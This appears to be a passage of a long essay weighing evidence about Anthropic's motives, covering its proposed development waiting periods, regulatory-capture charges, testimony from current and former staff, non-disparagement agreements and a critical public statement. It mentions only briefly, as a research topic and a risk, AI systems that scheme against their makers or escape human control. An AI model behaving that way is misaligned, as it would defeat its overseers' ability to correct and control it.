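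He proposed three steps. The first was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. In November he added a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next one.

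Lifland estimated that if this waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. If it kept this up as progress accelerated, the two milestones would come about two and four weeks later, respectively. Lifland's model suggests that the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

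Anthropic has therefore taken small steps alone and, in its prospectus and elsewhere, left the larger ones to the industry. One reason is legal. Fear of antitrust action may discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the public would benefit, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. But antitrust law cannot explain why Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days instead of 60, since a company can slow down without its rivals' agreement. Amodei's opposition to a general pause also suits Anthropic's business, which needs growing revenue to pay for computing power.

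Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" too. Karpf noted that the company asking everyone to slow down was the one winning the race. In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage."

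Whether the leading company gains from a slowdown depends on the kind of slowdown. If each new generation of models takes four months to build and Anthropic is one month ahead of its closest rival, it has the best model to itself for one month in every four. A rule that made everyone work at half speed would stretch each generation to eight months and Anthropic's lead to two. Anthropic would still have the best model to itself a quarter of the time, but each period of exclusive sales would last twice as long.

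A waiting period works differently. If every company must wait three months between generations, the cycle lengthens to seven months but the lead stays at one month, so Anthropic is alone at the top only a seventh of the time. Anthropic also gives up a larger advantage, because without limits the company with the best AI researcher can use it to build an even better one and pull further ahead. A waiting period slows that process, so the leader loses more than anyone else. Of the rules Amodei has proposed, this one is the hardest to explain as an attempt to lock in the companies' current ranking.

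His rivals' reactions are also evidence against the claim that Anthropic is trying to beat OpenAI by regulation. Karpf reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were trying to catch Anthropic, responded favorably to the September essay. They would have had little reason to do so if they expected the plan to lock them into second and third place. But all three companies could gain at the expense of newcomers, and a slower race would save each of them money, so their agreement is no evidence against the claim that the big labs would like to keep others out. Lawmakers could reduce the risk to newcomers by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

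### The price of taking these positions

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its positions on safety could bring political retaliation. Like its other risk disclosures, the warning is weak evidence of its motives, but the risk was real. A federal judge had already found that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism in the Pentagon dispute, and Amodei believes the company's lobbying for state laws caused some of the administration's hostility.

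Companies that want to capture a regulator usually try to befriend it. Anthropic instead supported state laws that the White House opposed, even though the White House controlled a large customer and the export rules that later took Fable offline. Anthropic may have been counting on friendlier officials in the states or after the next presidential election. But a company that wanted only to protect its market could have backed the same weak transparency rules more quietly and at much less risk.

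## What employees, former employees and former allies say

Outsiders learned what Anthropic was proposing to Congress only because someone leaked the draft. Employees see much more, such as how managers respond to safety objections and whether anyone talks about catastrophe in private. They are among the best witnesses to the company's motives, but those who speak publicly are not a representative sample of the staff.

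People who quit in protest often explain why publicly, while contented employees seldom speak out. If a tenth of the staff had serious doubts about the company and were 20 times as likely as the rest to speak publicly, about 69 percent of those who spoke would be doubters. Employees who hold shares, however, have a financial reason not to alarm investors. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company's listing created hundreds of millionaires. Some critics outside the company may also hold back, because the founders have pledged to give away roughly $112 billion and AI safety groups could hope for some of it.

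Readers can partly correct for these biases by looking for remarks that go against the speaker's interest or argument. For example, a shareholder has a financial reason not to say that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligent AI, and a critic who calls the staff sincere makes their own case against the company less persuasive.

### People who chose to join

After its early recruits from the AI safety movement, Anthropic attracted some well-known researchers from rivals. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that never received the computing power the company had promised it. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month to do similar work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed in August to focus on alignment but left after about six months.

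Leike could have worked almost anywhere, and he had just seen from the inside how OpenAI treated safety research. His move is good evidence that Anthropic looked better to him than OpenAI, though it doesn't show that he thought Anthropic was careful enough.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a large grantmaking organization to a job helping design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, eventually leading a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how badly it might go, and had written reports on AI systems that seek power or scheme against their makers. Carlsmith showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but wrote that it did not represent the company's views.

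Few people have thought about the dangers of AI for longer than Carlsmith, so he probably did not join Anthropic out of ignorance. But someone could take a job shaping Claude's character while doubting that Anthropic should build frontier models at all. Claude will have some character whoever designs it, and a person who expects Claude to become very powerful has a strong reason to want a say in it.

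These endorsements also come from a small circle. Open Philanthropy's main funder was Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and later wrote the long defense of Anthropic's revised safety policy, is married to Daniela Amodei. Such ties do not make anyone's judgment wrong, but five endorsements from people linked by funding, employment and marriage are weaker evidence than five from strangers.

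Some early employees have stayed and still approve of the company. One who joined in 2021 wrote in an online debate that Anthropic had seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well for humanity, and that this was still true. This employee has seen more of the company than almost any critic, and has probably become very rich from it.

### Ivan Vendrov's two essays

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes working at Anthropic in a junior role between October 2022 and May 2023. He wrote mostly from memory and changed details that could identify people.

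Several of Vendrov's memories support the founders' account of themselves. At lunch one day, someone said they were all there because they worried about human extinction. A colleague replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things, and an awkward pause followed. After the company brought in a sushi chef as a surprise, a co-founder told the staff they were not there to get rich and that he would have preferred rice and beans. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and said all the founders had done so. Vendrov could not tell whether the job depended on his agreeing.

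Only the co-founder's own staff heard the remark. He might still have made it for effect, because many of them were idealists he wanted to keep, but it did not improve Anthropic's reputation with the public or customers.

Vendrov was less impressed by the work. He had expected to help decide how to use AI for good, and found that his superiors had already chosen to automate tasks such as customer support. The revenue would help them raise money, train bigger models and do more research. He could not see how the company's approach to alignment would work on much more powerful systems, but he could not win the arguments about it. He remembers the leaders as very responsive to criticism.

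Vendrov's critical essay *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) argues that people at Anthropic will generally do whatever increases its power, as long as they still look like "the good guys," or at least no worse than Sam Altman. He thinks they sincerely want to look good to themselves, to each other and to history, and that the company makes serious sacrifices for this. He also thinks many individuals there pursue the good wholeheartedly. But he argues that thousands of people can coordinate only around something very simple, such as a flattering picture of themselves, and that the actual good is not simple enough.

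Vendrov's main evidence is what he saw of the policy team. He says the team explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser, in effect its department of AI, and so to influence decisions as grave as whether to go to war with China. The co-founder who recruited him had talked about having the trust of serious people in Washington, and Vendrov recalls deciding to join at that moment.

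Vendrov's theory explains why the same company could refuse the Pentagon's terms and also want so much influence over the government. It is hard to test because a company that sought influence purely to prevent a catastrophe would do most of the same things. The difference would show when the right decision made Anthropic look bad, or when nobody would ever find out about it. Vendrov left in 2023 and was too junior to see many decisions of that kind. He says he imagined the scene in which the founders agree to start the company in a dusty tent at a desert festival.

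### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only AI. Sharma also wrote of repeatedly seeing how hard it is to let values govern actions, both personally and inside the organization. Many people read the letter as a warning about Anthropic, but it named no decision that the company had gotten wrong, so it is weak evidence about what guides the company's decisions.

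Jacob Coxon's resignation that September reached a far larger audience. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

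Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized that company at least as harshly. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it much more likely that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic is the best known, told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also rejected the idea that the industry's warnings are advertising, writing that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade.

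Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

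Both men wrote about Anthropic when it was weeks away from raising money from the public. Their posts are good evidence that the fear inside the company is real and that Anthropic tolerates employees who express it. They also suggest that the company does not have a solution.

*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gave a similar account the same week. Benton thinks that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. But Benton describes many former colleagues as terrified of what they are building. Hubinger, Benton's former manager, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before anyone made money from language models. Benton was about to join METR, which needs the cooperation of AI companies to evaluate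 them. That gave Benton a reason to be polite about individual companies, but little reason to say that humanity might not survive.

Zarkesh, who left at about the same time, is confident Dario Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world" but is no longer sure the world is better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh credits the company with real sacrifices, including moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

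Zarkesh argues that people at Anthropic have a reason not to notice when competitors act responsibly. The company justifies its speed partly by saying that nobody else can be trusted to lead, and that justification weakens if OpenAI is more responsible than Anthropic thought. Zarkesh notes, for example, that OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, which AI companies normally guard closely. Competitors could use such figures to agree on a pace for the whole industry, and Zarkesh regards the disclosure as an olive branch.

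The founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders before they had a company to protect, so commercial interest did not cause their distrust. But it could make that distrust last after the facts have changed. After four months, Coxon noticed something similar, which sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic responds to OpenAI's disclosure with one of its own.

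Coxon, Benton, Zarkesh and Vendrov all criticize where Anthropic is heading, but each describes people who believe in the danger or in the purpose. Cynical colleagues would have made a better story, so these accounts are strong evidence that safety talk is not merely a means to another end, at least for the staff. They are weaker evidence about the founders, whom most employees rarely see making a difficult decision.

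### Agreements not to criticize

Some former employees may have stayed silent because they had promised to. Such promises became a public issue in May 2024 because of OpenAI's exit agreement. A passage that Willison (2024) posted describes the agreement as barring departing employees from ever criticizing the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned.

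Anthropic's terms were milder. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that summer that the company had never tied such agreements to equity. But it had included non-disparagement clauses by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing them since June 1. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns.

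McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A critic replied that the agreements were perfectly clear, because they prohibited any mention of the clause, and asked for clarification. McCandlish answered in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that the company was "not claiming" it had never offered such a confidential agreement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that hosted the exchange, objected that this did not answer the question and asked McCandlish to confirm that at least some employees had been asked to sign one.

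Lawyers often put such clauses in ordinary severance agreements, so Anthropic may have used them without much thought. It fixed the problem quickly, though only after a scandal at a competitor drew attention to it. The founder's first explanation was less candid than it should have been. The waiver covers concerns about safety, so a former employee who wanted to accuse the leaders of dishonesty or misleading lobbying might not be sure that it applied.

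OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements may have affected what Anthropic's founders said. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists more than 500 former OpenAI employees as possible signatories, including Jack Clark. If Dario Amodei also signed one, that could help explain why he spoke mildly about OpenAI's leaders in 2023 but harshly in 2025.

Ordinary confidentiality still limits what people can reveal. Vendrov chose which memories to share partly to respect the spirit of the agreements he had signed. Former employees can freely describe the mood of a company, but not its unreleased models or internal test results, which would be more useful for judging whether safety changes its decisions.

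### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI might escape human control or put too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first." It accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation." The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

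The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the statement charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning about it, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Each charge has a factual basis. But the word "quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced and defended at length. It fits the promises Anthropic dropped in 2024 much better.

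The roughly 90 people listed disagree about much else in AI. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. The list also includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

The wording allowed people with opposing views on regulation to sign. Those who want strict AI laws can object to "self-serving regulation" because Anthropic tried to weaken bills, while those who want hardly any laws can object because Anthropic supported bills. The list shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the 90 signatures do not show agreement on one explanation of its conduct.

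A few signatories have explained themselves elsewhere:

- Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." He is accusing Anthropic's leaders of self-deception, which requires them to believe what they say.
- Tegmark has said that all the AI companies succumb to their incentives, which is the displacement reading.
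- Soares holds the company to its own ideals and finds that it falls short.
- Holly Elmore comes closest to doubting the motives, but some of her objections would apply even to a sincere company.

The best-known reasons are therefore mostly about judgment or pressure, although the statement's use of "branding" sounds like an attack on motive. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models, which strict federal testing could burden.

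None of the statement's listed signatories gives Anthropic as a current or former employer, and Coxon, Benton, Zarkesh and Vendrov are not among them. These four may not have seen the statement before it was published, so their absence does not show that they refused to sign. But the harshest collective criticism of Anthropic comes from people who have not worked there, and former employees mostly describe its staff more generously.

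A spokesperson defended Anthropic in Nolan's article on the company's culture, published ten days later. The spokesperson repeated the idea of a race to the top and said that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center," but neither remark addressed any of the three charges.

### The break with former allies

For most of its history, Anthropic had the support of people who worked on AI safety elsewhere, but by the time it went public, some prominent ones had turned against it. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

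Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." He said many researchers thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

A researcher could make that second remark while believing that Anthropic is the most careful company and without doubting its founders' sincerity. Suppose Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of building superintelligence first and a 10 percent chance of losing control of it if it does. Suppose two rivals each have a 25 percent chance of building it first and a 15 percent chance of losing control. Anthropic is then the most likely to cause the disaster, at 5 percent against 3.75 percent for each rival.

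Other observers have not broken with the company. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic had made substantial sacrifices to take bold stands and had built a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. Mowshowitz thinks it can be the best available company and still not be good enough. During an earlier debate, another commentator accepted that Anthropic had done various shady things but said its critics often tried to lower trust in the company rather than understand it. The commentator argued that critics should first say what standard of behavior they expect, because leaders sometimes have to change their minds.

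The disappointment of former allies deserves more weight than the hostility of people who never liked Anthropic, because the allies once had good reason to believe in it. But many of them changed their minds because of the weakened safety policy, the leaked bill and the race toward self-improving AI. A reader who has already considered those events would count them twice by treating the resulting anger as further evidence.

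The break could also change the company. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Coxon has urged researchers at AI companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions." If the most worried employees leave and people like them stop applying, the remaining staff will be less likely to object when a launch date conflicts with a safety test. Employees who stay to raise such objections may be right to, but they also have the most to lose by leaving because of their shares.
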